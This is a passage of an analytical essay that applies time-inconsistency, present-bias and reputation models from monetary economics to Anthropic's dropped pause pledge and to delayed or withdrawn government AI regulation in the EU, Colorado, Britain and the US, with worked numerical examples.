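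It matters more for what a pause would achieve. Other companies and governments might take notice if Anthropic stopped training because a model was clearly dangerous, but if it stopped because it could not rule out danger, Karnofsky expects most people would see the pause as crying wolf. A pause would then set Anthropic back as much as before and do less good. This is a real change in circumstances and the strongest part of Anthropic's case.

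Even so, learning that a foreseen possibility has come true is different from meeting one that the plan didn't cover. The 2023 policy, as written, required Anthropic to pause even if governments had done nothing and ordinary rivals were catching up, so it already covered those circumstances. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, either it had never fully intended what the text implied, or it had changed its mind about what to do in a situation it had foreseen.

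The timing also fits poorly with present bias. A present-biased planner backs out when the time comes to make the sacrifice, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge when it thought the next thresholds might be as much as two years away. Karnofsky does say the old policy was already causing problems every day by distorting the company's planning and risk assessment. But the main sacrifice, a long pause, was still in the future.

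### Why a race is not enough

A race can put a developer that holds back at a disadvantage without making anybody's plan inconsistent. Anthropic's argument about rivals therefore need not be the same as Kydland and Prescott's, though the two can sound alike because both involve other people's decisions.

Suppose that pausing is worth 4 to a company if its rivals pause too, and −3 if they don't. Not pausing is worth 0. In 2023 the company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rivals will pause, perhaps because a law will make them. A pause is then worth:

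0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = +1.2

By 2026 it thinks that the chance is only 30 percent:

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9

The company gives up on pausing because the odds have changed. It would have done the same if it had kept its plan secret. If it had put the chance at 30 percent all along, it would never have sincerely planned to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The race would have been just as intense, but the company would not have reversed itself.

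The example also shows why an unconditional pledge is puzzling. If there is a 60 percent chance that rivals will pause, a promise to pause only if they do is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, twice as much as the unconditional pledge. A company would do better with the conditional promise, unless an unconditional one made rivals more likely to pause.

Suppose it did. With a conditional promise, the chance that rivals pause is 30 percent, and the expected payoff is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With an unconditional promise, the chance rises to 70 percent, and the expected payoff is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. The unconditional pledge is now the best plan. But if the rivals carry on anyway, the company will want to break it, because pausing alone has a payoff of −3. It knew from the start that this had a 30 percent chance of happening, so nothing unforeseen has happened. This plan is time-inconsistent in the same way as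 the government's promise to halt an unsafeguarded model.

Whether Anthropic was in this position depends on why it made the pledge unconditional. It certainly hoped to influence its rivals. But it justified the pause by the danger of its own models, which would have been a reason to pause whether or not anyone followed. Karnofsky doubts that a pledge could have influenced rivals much. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of them "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If he is right, the pledge in the example would leave the odds unchanged, and making it unconditional would have been a mistake from the beginning.

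Restraint may also be less damaging than the argument about rivals implies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the six-week delay in November 2026. But a short delay to one release is very different from stopping development for years, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

### Who relied on the pledge

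If Anthropic's pledge failed for the same reason as a government's promise of patents, making the pledge must have brought the company a benefit that it could keep after dropping the pledge.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund count eleven more companies that have since done the same. Governments followed with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which all require leading developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that the voluntary policies helped to shape these rules.

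It is hard to know how much of this the pledge caused. METR was consulting several parties about such policies, and the British government was asking companies for them, so other companies might have published something similar anyway. More importantly, adopting a similar policy does not show reliance on the pledge, because OpenAI could do so without believing that Anthropic would ever pause.

Unlike cancelling a patent, dropping the pledge could also undo some of these gains. The laws will remain in force whatever Anthropic does, but they mainly require transparency, and Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring companies to pause under certain conditions. Other companies can rewrite their policies as easily as Anthropic did, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use its decision as an excuse.

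Staff may also have relied on the pledge. Critics say that people chose careers because of it, which would be reliance in the full sense. Defenders have asked for specific examples, and few people have given any in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't say how often that practice was the pledge to pause.

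If some employees joined Anthropic because of its pause pledge, the company keeps the work they have already done. But they can leave, and people now considering a job there may give less weight to its promises. Williams and Freund report that some people have already lost trust in its commitments.

So Anthropic probably did gain from the pledge, and it has kept at least part of the gain. But with patents, inventors' reliance on the promise also creates the temptation to break it. Anthropic's stated reasons for avoiding a pause were its rivals' progress and the difficulty of securing its models, and it would have faced both even if nobody had believed the pledge. If rivals did improve their safeguards because of Anthropic's example, a pause would even have been easier to justify, since the companies taking the lead would have been less dangerous.

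A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. By 2026 the pledge had already helped to produce similar policies, new laws and perhaps some recruits, while any losses from a long pause still lay ahead. A company that considered only future gains and losses would have had less reason to keep its promise than in 2023, as Kydland and Prescott would predict. But a company could also have dropped the policy then because it had discovered a flaw in it.

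To tell these apart, we would need to know whether Anthropic expected in 2023 that it would want to abandon the pledge once others had responded. The closest thing to public evidence of this is Karnofsky's remark that he expected to figure something out. He was not working for Anthropic then, and METR was openly recommending an escape clause based on their work together. His remark shows that one of the designers foresaw the problem, but not that Anthropic planned to benefit from the promise and then break it.

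## Government promises on AI that were delayed or withdrawn

Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, and several governments have announced rules for AI and later postponed, weakened or cancelled them. The table shows four examples.

| Promise | First due | What the government did | Who was in office | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: duties for high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | Postponed them once, by up to 16 months | Same Commission president, newly elected Parliament | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
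| Colorado: duties to prevent discrimination by AI | February 2026 | Postponed them once, then replaced them with a narrower law | Same governor | New law due on 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| United Kingdom: binding law on the most powerful models | No date | Never introduced a bill | Same party, new prime minister in July 2026 | International agreement to come first |
| United States: reporting duties for developers of the largest models | Already in force | Revoked them in January 2025 | New president from the other party | Still revoked |

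These governments promised to regulate AI, not to halt or slow it, and the EU and Colorado rules mostly concern everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The cases are still informative because, as with a promised halt, companies decide whether to prepare before the government decides whether to carry out its promise.

But we can't infer from these cases how a government would act when facing a catastrophe. A rule about hiring software costs far less than a halt and addresses a smaller danger. In the halt model, a promise becomes easier to keep as the danger grows, so a government that backed down on a hiring software rule might still stop an AI model that it thought could kill thousands of people. The British promise is the closest of these to a promise to slow AI, because it concerned the most powerful AI models.

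To choose between the explanations, we need to know whether companies had already acted on the promise and whether the government gained from this before relaxing the promise. We also need to know how often the government moved the date and whether the same people were still in charge.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. Some of the most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product. Their makers must manage the risks and show that each system meets the Act's requirements. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products.

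On 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed both deadlines, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products. In the preamble, lawmakers explain that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were behind schedule, which made complying more burdensome than they had expected.

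In the halt model, a developer is unprepared because it expects the government to give way. According to the EU, it was mainly standards bodies and national governments that were unprepared. A company that wanted to comply had no finished standard to follow. The simplest explanation for the delay is therefore that these bodies and governments were not ready.

Expectations of a delay could still have contributed to it. Companies' own experts help to write European standards, so a company that hoped for a delay could have helped to cause one. National governments might also have hurried less if they thought the deadline would move. But governments that failed to name their authorities by August 2025, as the Act required, were already late when the European Commission first proposed a delay that November. The EU's explanation does not suggest that anyone was slow on purpose, though lawmakers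 would be unlikely to say so in a preamble.

The Commission had originally proposed tying the delay to the lack of standards that caused it. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the duties for uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. The duties for products would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028.

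The final law dropped the condition and kept only the latest start dates. Even if the standards are ready in January 2027, the rules on hiring software will not apply until December. Under the original proposal, they could have applied from July. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the length of the delay no longer depends on when the standards are ready, even though their lateness was supposed to justify it.

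The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be exempt, but not one launched in January 2028. This exemption was already in the AI Act, but the delay extends it to another 16 months of products. The incentive is similar to a developer's incentive to build data centres before the government decides on a halt, though probably weaker, since most AI products need frequent updates.

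The EU probably had other motives besides late standards. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists the AI law among ten packages to simplify European legislation on subjects from chemicals to defence. One of the Parliament's negotiators, in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, wanted to "make it easier to build AI in Europe". Europeans had also elected a new Parliament since the old one passed the Act. The EU's priorities seem to have shifted towards economic growth, though not towards leniency in everything, since the simplification law also bans AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

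The EU relaxed its AI rules because compliance was proving too difficult, so the Kydland-Prescott explanation does not fit. In that explanation, a government breaks its promise because people have already acted on it, as when it cancels patents once the inventions exist. Some companies had acted on the EU's rules, since *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, advises that many organisations will have to revisit their compliance plans. But the EU gained little from the work that companies had already done.

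A single long postponement is also weak evidence of present bias, especially when it has a practical reason. A second would be stronger evidence if the standards were ready and the EU still found the burden too great as December 2027 approached.

Other parts of the Act have gone ahead. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can start only once countries have set those authorities up, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. The postponement did not cover the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties relate more closely to the dangers a halt would address.

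### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado comes closest to the pattern of short postponements that present bias predicts. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed one of the first broad state AI laws in the United States. It would have required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions such as hiring. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the law was first due to take effect in February 2026, the state later postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that will take effect on 1 January 2027.

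The original law will therefore never take effect. Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that its successor drops several broad obligations, including the duty of care. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the remaining provisions mostly cover transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them.

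Colorado's first postponement fits a present-biased government, because the costs to local businesses would have started at once, while the benefits of less discrimination would have built up slowly. The repeal fits less well, because a present-biased government would be expected to move the same duties to 2027, but Colorado decided it did not want some of them at all.

A present-biased government that foresees its own reversals might do this, however. In the earlier example, a pause that costs 6 and yields 8 a year later is worth 1.4 in advance but −0.4 on the day, when β is 0.7. Compare a lighter rule that costs 2 and yields 4:

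In advance: 0.7 × (4 − 2) = +1.4

On the day: 0.7 × 4 − 2 = +0.8

The two look equally good in advance, but the government would carry out only the lighter one. Colorado's legislators may have cut the law down to what they expected they could carry out. If so, the new law should take effect on time unless something outside their control prevents it.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that the people in charge may have doubted the 2024 law from the start. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on revisions ever since Polis signed the original, and Ropes & Gray trace the new law partly to the governor's own criticisms. Lawmakers postponed the 2024 law because they had not yet agreed on a replacement. If they saw it as a draft with a deadline and never firmly favoured it, they did not reverse a preference by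 dropping it.

Federal pressure also increased while the law was waiting to take effect. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws and that this was part of the background to the repeal. In May 2024, six months before the presidential election, the state could not have been sure that this pressure would come.

Some businesses relied on the original promise. Proskauer, which advises employers, told those preparing for June 2026 to redirect their plans towards the new law. Colorado may benefit a little from their work, for example if an employer has already found and fixed a biased hiring tool, but this is a weak motive for repeal. Many businesses would have made their final preparations in the last weeks before the deadline, so a state that wanted the benefits of compliance before relaxing the rules would have done better to wait.

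The new date, January 2027, is also uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in court, and LawFuel notes that enforcement depends on rules from the state's attorney general, which are subject to a court stay. If enforcement is delayed for that reason, the delay will not be evidence of present bias in Colorado's government.

### Britain's missing law

Britain never set a date for its promise to regulate AI, so it had no formal deadline to move. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, contrasts this with Labour's more tentative wording in office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Coulter, in *Britain's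 new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, reported that the programme had more than 35 bills but no specific AI law.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By December the government had decided to seek an international agreement before passing its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue that agreement.

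These delays look like present bias, because Labour kept the aim for two years but repeatedly found a reason not to act on it yet. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology across several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). That change doesn't explain the delays, because both men are Labour politicians and Starmer's government had already left the bill out in May.

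The government's reasons have changed more than its decision. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that anonymous Labour sources attributed the delay in early 2025 to wanting to please the Trump administration. In October 2026, Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train the most advanced language models there anyway. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim was overstated, because training on unlicensed material generally exposes a developer to a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

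In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason, that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because the government has given three different reasons for the same inaction, it is hard to believe that any one change in circumstances caused it.

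Reynolds's reason deserves the most attention because it is likely to become stronger. The more useful American models become, the more Britain would lose if their makers withheld them. Britain's dependence on foreign developers was already clear in 2024, so this isn't wholly new information, but losing access would probably do more harm now. An international agreement would help, because a company could not escape the rules by avoiding one country. The prospect of one also gives a government that prefers to wait a respectable reason to do so. If the G20 reaches an agreement in 2027 and Britain still postpones its law, present bias will look like a more likely explanation for the delay.

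A Kydland-Prescott explanation works only if somebody relied on the promise. Companies could hardly comply with a law that had no text. They do let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, perhaps partly to avoid being forced to, and the government might have thought this cooperation made a law unnecessary. But the institute dates from 2023, before Labour took office, so the manifesto did not create this arrangement.

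The arrangement also seems less secure than it was. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, describes weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep this access. One would expect this if companies had stopped fearing a law, but tighter American control of advanced models would have had the same effect.

Voters are a better candidate. A party makes a manifesto promise to win votes, and it keeps those votes until the next election whatever it does with the promise. Labour weakened its wording less than two weeks after the 2024 election, when little could have happened to change its mind. This timing fits expectations-based inconsistency. But few people are likely to have chosen a party for its policy on advanced AI, so Labour had little to gain by making the promise and little reason to regret it later.

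Britain moved towards stricter rules in one respect in October 2026, when the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as allowing the government to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

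A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. They pointed out that testing depends on voluntary cooperation and that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt the release of a model. Of the missing powers, that one matters most to a promise to slow AI.

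### A new president in Washington

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Neither time inconsistency nor present bias explains Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Both theories are about planners who drop their own plans, and Trump had neither made this plan nor agreed with it. A present-biased president would have kept the aim and postponed the reporting duties, but Trump set no new date. In Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency, the president who issued the order would have been tempted to drop it once companies had complied, but there is no reason to think that Biden's party would have revoked it in January 2025 if it had won the election.

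The new administration's wider policy also suggests that its aims differed from its predecessor's, as did those of the administration that repealed its predecessor's rules on vehicle emissions. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new administration's approach to regulation as "comparatively brakes-off". TechRepublic reports that Vice President Vance criticized Europe for "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

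A change of government wasn't a complete surprise either. Everybody knew in 2023 that there would be an election the following year and that the next president could cancel the order with a signature, but nobody knew who would win. The order would therefore have failed even if it was sincere and sensible and the president who issued it wanted to keep it to the end.

### Washington's turn away from a light touch

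The Trump administration later seemed to go back on a promise of its own, this time toward stricter rules. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a May opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Juan Londono writes that the administration proposed a light-touch national framework for AI and appeared to back away from it a couple of months later. Some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would require developers to get approval before release.

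Londono works for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, and he opposes the change. He also describes an unresolved fight inside the administration. His article is therefore better evidence that officials were seriously considering stricter rules than that they had adopted them.

This could be expectations-based inconsistency if the administration promised light regulation to attract data centres and then tightened it because companies had built them. The investment was large enough to matter.

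But the details don't fit well. According to Londono, the administration became alarmed by new models such as Claude Mythos and ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find and exploit software weaknesses quickly and cheaply. He explains that such a model could let even an amateur launch a large cyberattack. That risk would have alarmed officials just as much if they had never promised light regulation.

The administration also had a lot to lose by disappointing investors, since much of the planned spending was still to come. A government trying to exploit past investment would be more likely to tax existing data centres than to require approval before release, because an approval requirement would mainly affect future models.

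The earlier spending may still have made it easier to tighten the rules, even if it was not the motive. In early 2025, strict rules might have driven the first wave of data centres abroad, but by mid-2026 those buildings were in place. A stronger claim would require evidence that officials argued the companies had invested too much to leave.

Changed circumstances are the better explanation, although the danger was not completely new. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already described growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. It also explained that governments find the timing difficult because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A light touch until the danger becomes clearer is a reasonable response.

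Londono asks whether an administration that reacts this way to every advance ever had a policy. It could have had one by stating in advance which AI abilities would lead to stricter rules. Companies could then have invested knowing that light regulation would end when, for example, a model could break into a well-defended network by itself. Without such a condition, investors would think officials had broken a promise even if they were responding honestly to new evidence.

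## Whether a rational audience could have believed the promises

Investors who suspect that a government will tighten its rules later have good reason not to invest now. Similarly, people will give an AI company little credit for promising to pause if they expect it to back out. If the audience is rational and the promiser can't commit itself, nobody should believe the promise. Stokey writes that people who foresee the government's change of incentives "refuse to be misled in the first place". This is the hardest objection to explaining broken AI promises with Kydland and Prescott's argument, because the argument would then explain why promises to slow AI are missing, but not why companies and governments make and later break them.

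### A pledge that nobody should believe

Suppose a company pledges to pause once its models become dangerous. If people believe the pledge, the company gains 6 from being trusted and imitated. When it pauses, it will lose 5 and gain 2, for example by lowering the risk of a disaster that would ruin the company.

In advance: 6 + 2 − 5 = +3

When the pause is due: 2 − 5 = −3

By the time the pause is due, the company already has the 6, so it does better by breaking the pledge. But its staff, investors and rivals can work this out too. They expect it to break the pledge, so they give it nothing. The company ends up with 0, although a binding pledge would have brought it 3.

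The one-period inflation example has the same feature. People expect inflation of 2 and get it, so the government never surprises anybody.

A company might still publish a pledge that nobody believes, because it loses nothing by doing so. Dropping the pledge later would look like breaking a promise, even though nobody had relied on it and so the company had gained nothing by making it.

The objection matters less for a government that threatens to halt an AI model. In the paper's model of this threat, the developer's doubt itself leads to a visible breach, and the threat can be worth making even if the developer thinks the government will probably back down.

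### How reputation can make a promise believable

A company or government that makes promises year after year has a reason to keep them, because people will remember. Barro and Gordon add this incentive to the inflation example. In their model, people trust the government's announced rule as long as last year's inflation was what they expected. If it wasn't, they expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the government again.

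The government compares what it would gain this year by breaking its rule with what it would lose next year because people had stopped trusting it. Barro and Gordon call the gain the temptation and the loss the enforcement. They multiply the loss by a discount factor, q, because a loss next year counts for less today. A promise is believable only if the discounted enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

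With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 2, breaking a promise of zero inflation that people believe improves the government's result by 2. The year of distrust that follows worsens its result by 2, which counts as 2q today. Because q is below 1, the gain always exceeds the loss, if only narrowly. When q is 0.9, for example, the loss is 1.8. Rational people therefore won't believe the promise.

They will believe a less ambitious promise. If the rule allows inflation of π, the two amounts are:

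Temptation = ½(2 − π)²

Enforcement = q × ½(4 − π²)

Setting them equal and cancelling what they share leaves 2 − π = q(2 + π), so the lowest inflation that the government can credibly promise is:

π = 2(1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is about 0.11 when q is 0.9, which is almost as good as zero. It rises to 0.67 when q is 0.5, and returns to 2 when the government cares nothing about next year. By the same logic, people might believe a company that promised to delay a release by a few weeks, but not one that promised to stop development for years.

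Barro and Gordon's result depends on how long the distrust lasts. If it lasted two years instead of one, a promiser who broke a promise of zero would lose 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 and gain only 2, so people could believe the ideal promise. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine how long a loss of reputation lasts. Reputation can support a promise in their model, but we can't use the model to work out how much reputation any real promiser has.

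People also have to be able to see whether the promiser has kept its word. Stokey compares two targets for a central bank, the exchange rate and the growth rate of the money supply. Everybody can see the exchange rate, but people have to infer money growth from inflation, which also moves for other reasons. With the money target, they will sometimes stop trusting a bank that has kept its word. A bank that relies on its reputation may therefore prefer the exchange rate target, even if it makes inflation less stable.

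Arifovic and Sargent (2003), in *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, built a similar difficulty into an experiment on Kydland and Prescott's problem. One participant, acting as the policymaker, set inflation subject to a random error, and other participants forecast it. Forecasters surprised by high inflation could not be sure whether the policymaker had chosen it or the random error had caused it.

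A promise not to train an AI model has the same weakness as the money target. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see what it is training. The company might not announce an internal pause, and then it would get no credit for keeping its word. Reputation should therefore do more to make a promise about releases credible than one about training.

Reputation answers half of the objection, because it can give a rational audience reason to believe a promise that no law enforces. But the government in Barro and Gordon's model makes only promises that people know it will keep, so the model still contains no broken promises.

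### When no later decision remains

Reputation makes a promise believable only if the promiser has something to lose later. In a footnote, Barro and Gordon point out that this fails if everybody knows which period is the last. A government has no reason to protect its reputation in the final year, so it will break its promise then, and people will expect this. Since they will distrust it in the final year anyway, it also loses nothing by breaking its promise the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so people never trust it.

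In the pledge example, whether the company keeps its pledge depends on what it would lose later by breaking it. Suppose it makes a new pledge on the same terms every year, and q is 0.9. Breaking this year's pledge saves it 3. If it is then distrusted for a year, it loses next year's gain of 3, which is worth 2.7 today and isn't quite enough to deter it. Two years of distrust would deter it, because it would lose gains worth 5.13 today. But if this year's pledge is the last, the company has no future gains to lose, so it breaks the pledge.

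A company can gain by breaking its pledge even when nobody knows in advance which decision will be the last. Suppose each decision has an even chance of being the last, because the new AI model may settle which company wins the race. Each further year then counts 0.45 times as much as the one before. Even if people never trusted the company again, it would lose only about 2.5, less than the 3 it saves by breaking the pledge. Barro and Gordon also treat an uncertain ending as a lower value of q, the discount factor.

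An AI company's decision whether to pause before a very dangerous model is more like a last decision than a central bank's decision whether to keep to its inflation target, because the central bank has to persuade the public again next year. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research may think it will have little further use for a reputation for pausing. If the model is as dangerous as those the pledge was meant to cover, there may also be nobody left to hold the company to account.

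Few decisions are the last, though. A company that breaks a pledge still needs staff, customers and governments that will grant it permission, and all of them may trust it less in other matters. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, notes that various mechanisms can motivate officeholders to behave well even when they are about to leave.

A race can weaken the effect of reputation in two ways at once. Barro and Gordon predict high inflation in wartime partly because surprise inflation is then worth more to the government, and partly because the government gives less weight to the future. Similarly, strong competition means that an AI company loses more by pausing and is less certain to still be a leading developer in two years. Concern for its reputation is therefore least likely to make the company keep a pledge when it is most tempted to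 break it.

### Doubt about who is promising

For people to trust a promise and then see it broken, they must be unsure what the promiser will do. Economists modeled this doubt in the 1980s by supposing that a government either has bound itself and will keep its promise, or can't commit and does whatever is best at each date. The public can tell the two kinds apart only by watching what they do.

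Suppose people think there is a 70 percent chance that the company with the pause pledge is the kind that keeps its word. They give it 70 percent of the full reward, or 4.2. A company that keeps the pledge then gains 4.2 − 3 = 1.2, and one that breaks it gains 4.2. Both kinds therefore make the pledge. If people are right about the odds, three in ten such pledges will end in a visible breach, even though nobody made a mistake.

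This doesn't work if people are too suspicious. If they think the chance that a company will keep its word is below 50 percent, the reward for pledging is less than 3, so a company that intends to keep its word would lose by making the pledge. Only companies that don't intend to keep their word would make it, and an audience that understood this would not reward them.

But the companies in this example know they will have to pause, whereas real pledges require a pause only if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected loss from keeping the pledge is 0.6 instead of 3, so an honest company will make the pledge as long as people think it has more than a 10 percent chance of keeping its word. A pledge can therefore be worth making even to an audience that expects most companies to break theirs if a pause is required.

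Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, study how an economy develops while the government and the public are learning about each other. Barro works out a similar case in which the government has a fixed term. At first, an uncommitted government has good reason to behave like a committed one, because every year of low inflation helps it keep people's trust. As the end of its term approaches, that trust becomes less valuable, and the government becomes more likely to break its promise.

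The table applies Barro's formulas to the earlier inflation example. The government holds office for ten years and doesn't discount the future. The public initially thinks there is a one in eight chance that the government is committed to zero inflation. Each row assumes that the government has kept its promise so far.

| Year | Chance, in the public's view, that the government is committed | Chance that an uncommitted government breaks its promise this year | Inflation the public expects |
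|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 12.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 57% | 1 |
| 9 | 25% | 67% | 1 |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 1 |

For seven years the public fully believes the promise, even though it thinks the government is probably not committed, because it knows that even an uncommitted government will keep inflation at zero during those years. From the eighth year on, an uncommitted government effectively chooses at random each year, with uneven odds, whether to keep the promise. If the government keeps it, people become more confident that the government is committed, since an uncommitted one would often have broken the promise by then. When the government finally breaks the promise, inflation is 2, while people had expected 1. After that they expect 2 every year.

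When people are unsure what kind of government they have, their uncertainty can keep inflation at zero for most of its term, with no formal commitment. Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, describes this as a central result of the work by Barro and by Backus and Driffill. If people knew exactly what kind of government they had, the promise would fail in the last year, and therefore in every earlier year.

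A government that keeps its promises is still harmed when the public doubts them. In years 8 to 10, a committed government keeps inflation at zero while people expect 1, and its loss from lower employment is 2 each year. Backus and Driffill (1984) say in *Inflation and Reputation* that their results show why attempts to reduce inflation may lead to a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible. Similarly, an AI company that really would pause gets less credit for its pledge than it deserves, because other companies could make the same pledge and not mean it.

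Anthropic's record resembles this pattern in one respect. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in 2025, when it could do so without a long pause, and it dropped the pledge before it had to make a much larger sacrifice. But in Barro's model, an uncommitted government acts like a committed one until it gains by breaking its promise. A company behaving this way would have kept the pledge, and the trust that came with it, until a pause was due. Anthropic announced the change well before then and lost some trust as a result. This counts against the idea that it was only imitating a company that keeps its word.

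### When a shock breaks a promise that people believed

People may also have good reason to believe a promise that the company later breaks because circumstances change unexpectedly. Suppose breaking the pause pledge would lose the company 4 in trust and save it only 3, so the company intends to keep the pledge. Then a rival makes sudden progress, which raises the harm a pause would do to the company from 5 to 7. Breaking the pledge now saves 5, so the company breaks it. If people had put the chance of such a shock at 10 percent, they would still have given the pledge 90 percent of its full reward.

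In this case, the company needed its reputation to hold it to the pledge because the plan was time-inconsistent, and its reputation was no longer enough once circumstances changed. A company that blames its rivals may therefore accurately explain why it broke the promise when it did, but not why the promise was fragile.

Barro and Gordon show that a government can surprise people without breaking a promise. Suppose each point of surprise inflation is worth 1 to the government in a calm year and 3 in an emergency. The two are equally likely, and people form their expectations before they know which it will be. If the government could bind itself, the best rule would be inflation of −1 in calm years and +1 in emergencies. People would expect zero inflation on average and be surprised every year.

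Loss in a calm year: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

Loss in an emergency: 0.5 − 3 = −2.5

The average is −0.5, which is better than the 0 the government would get from zero inflation every year. But the government has to accept the loss of 1.5 in calm years, because otherwise people would expect inflation above zero on average and the emergency measure would work less well. Barro and Gordon compare this to investing in credibility when doing so sacrifices little, so that it can be used when it matters most. An AI company that wants people to accept exceptions in an emergency would similarly have to show restraint at other times, at some loss to itself.

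### The case that sensible policymakers keep their word

Duffy and Heinemann (2018) note that economists still disagree about whether central banks should have discretion. John Taylor, Bennett McCallum and Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, have argued in different ways that sensible policymakers can recognise Kydland and Prescott's trap and avoid it. On this view, central bankers stop trying to surprise people once they understand that people will see through the attempt.

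Fischer raises the same doubt when he asks whether policymakers with discretion would always take the short-run gain, or might consider how taking it would affect future expectations. He notes that governments rarely impose surprise taxes and usually honour the pensions people have been counting on.

In the one-period example, a central banker who understands the trap still can't gain by refusing to inflate. If people expect inflation of 2, delivering zero raises the loss from 2 to 4. Delivering zero makes sense only if it changes what people expect later. Suppose people see zero inflation once and then expect it every year. The loss is 2 higher in the first year and 2 lower in each later year. With q at 0.9, the reductions over the next two years more than offset the first-year increase, so a patient central banker should refuse to inflate. But this is a version of the reputation argument,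 and it depends on there being later years.

Defenders of Kydland and Prescott can also reply that policymakers who keep their promises often have help doing so. For example, a legislature can appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the average voter does. But if every kept promise counts as proof of some hidden commitment, no evidence could contradict the theory. Fischer sets a fairer test by asking how the theory explains why countries managed to suppress inflation until the end of the First World War, and why some have done worse than others since.

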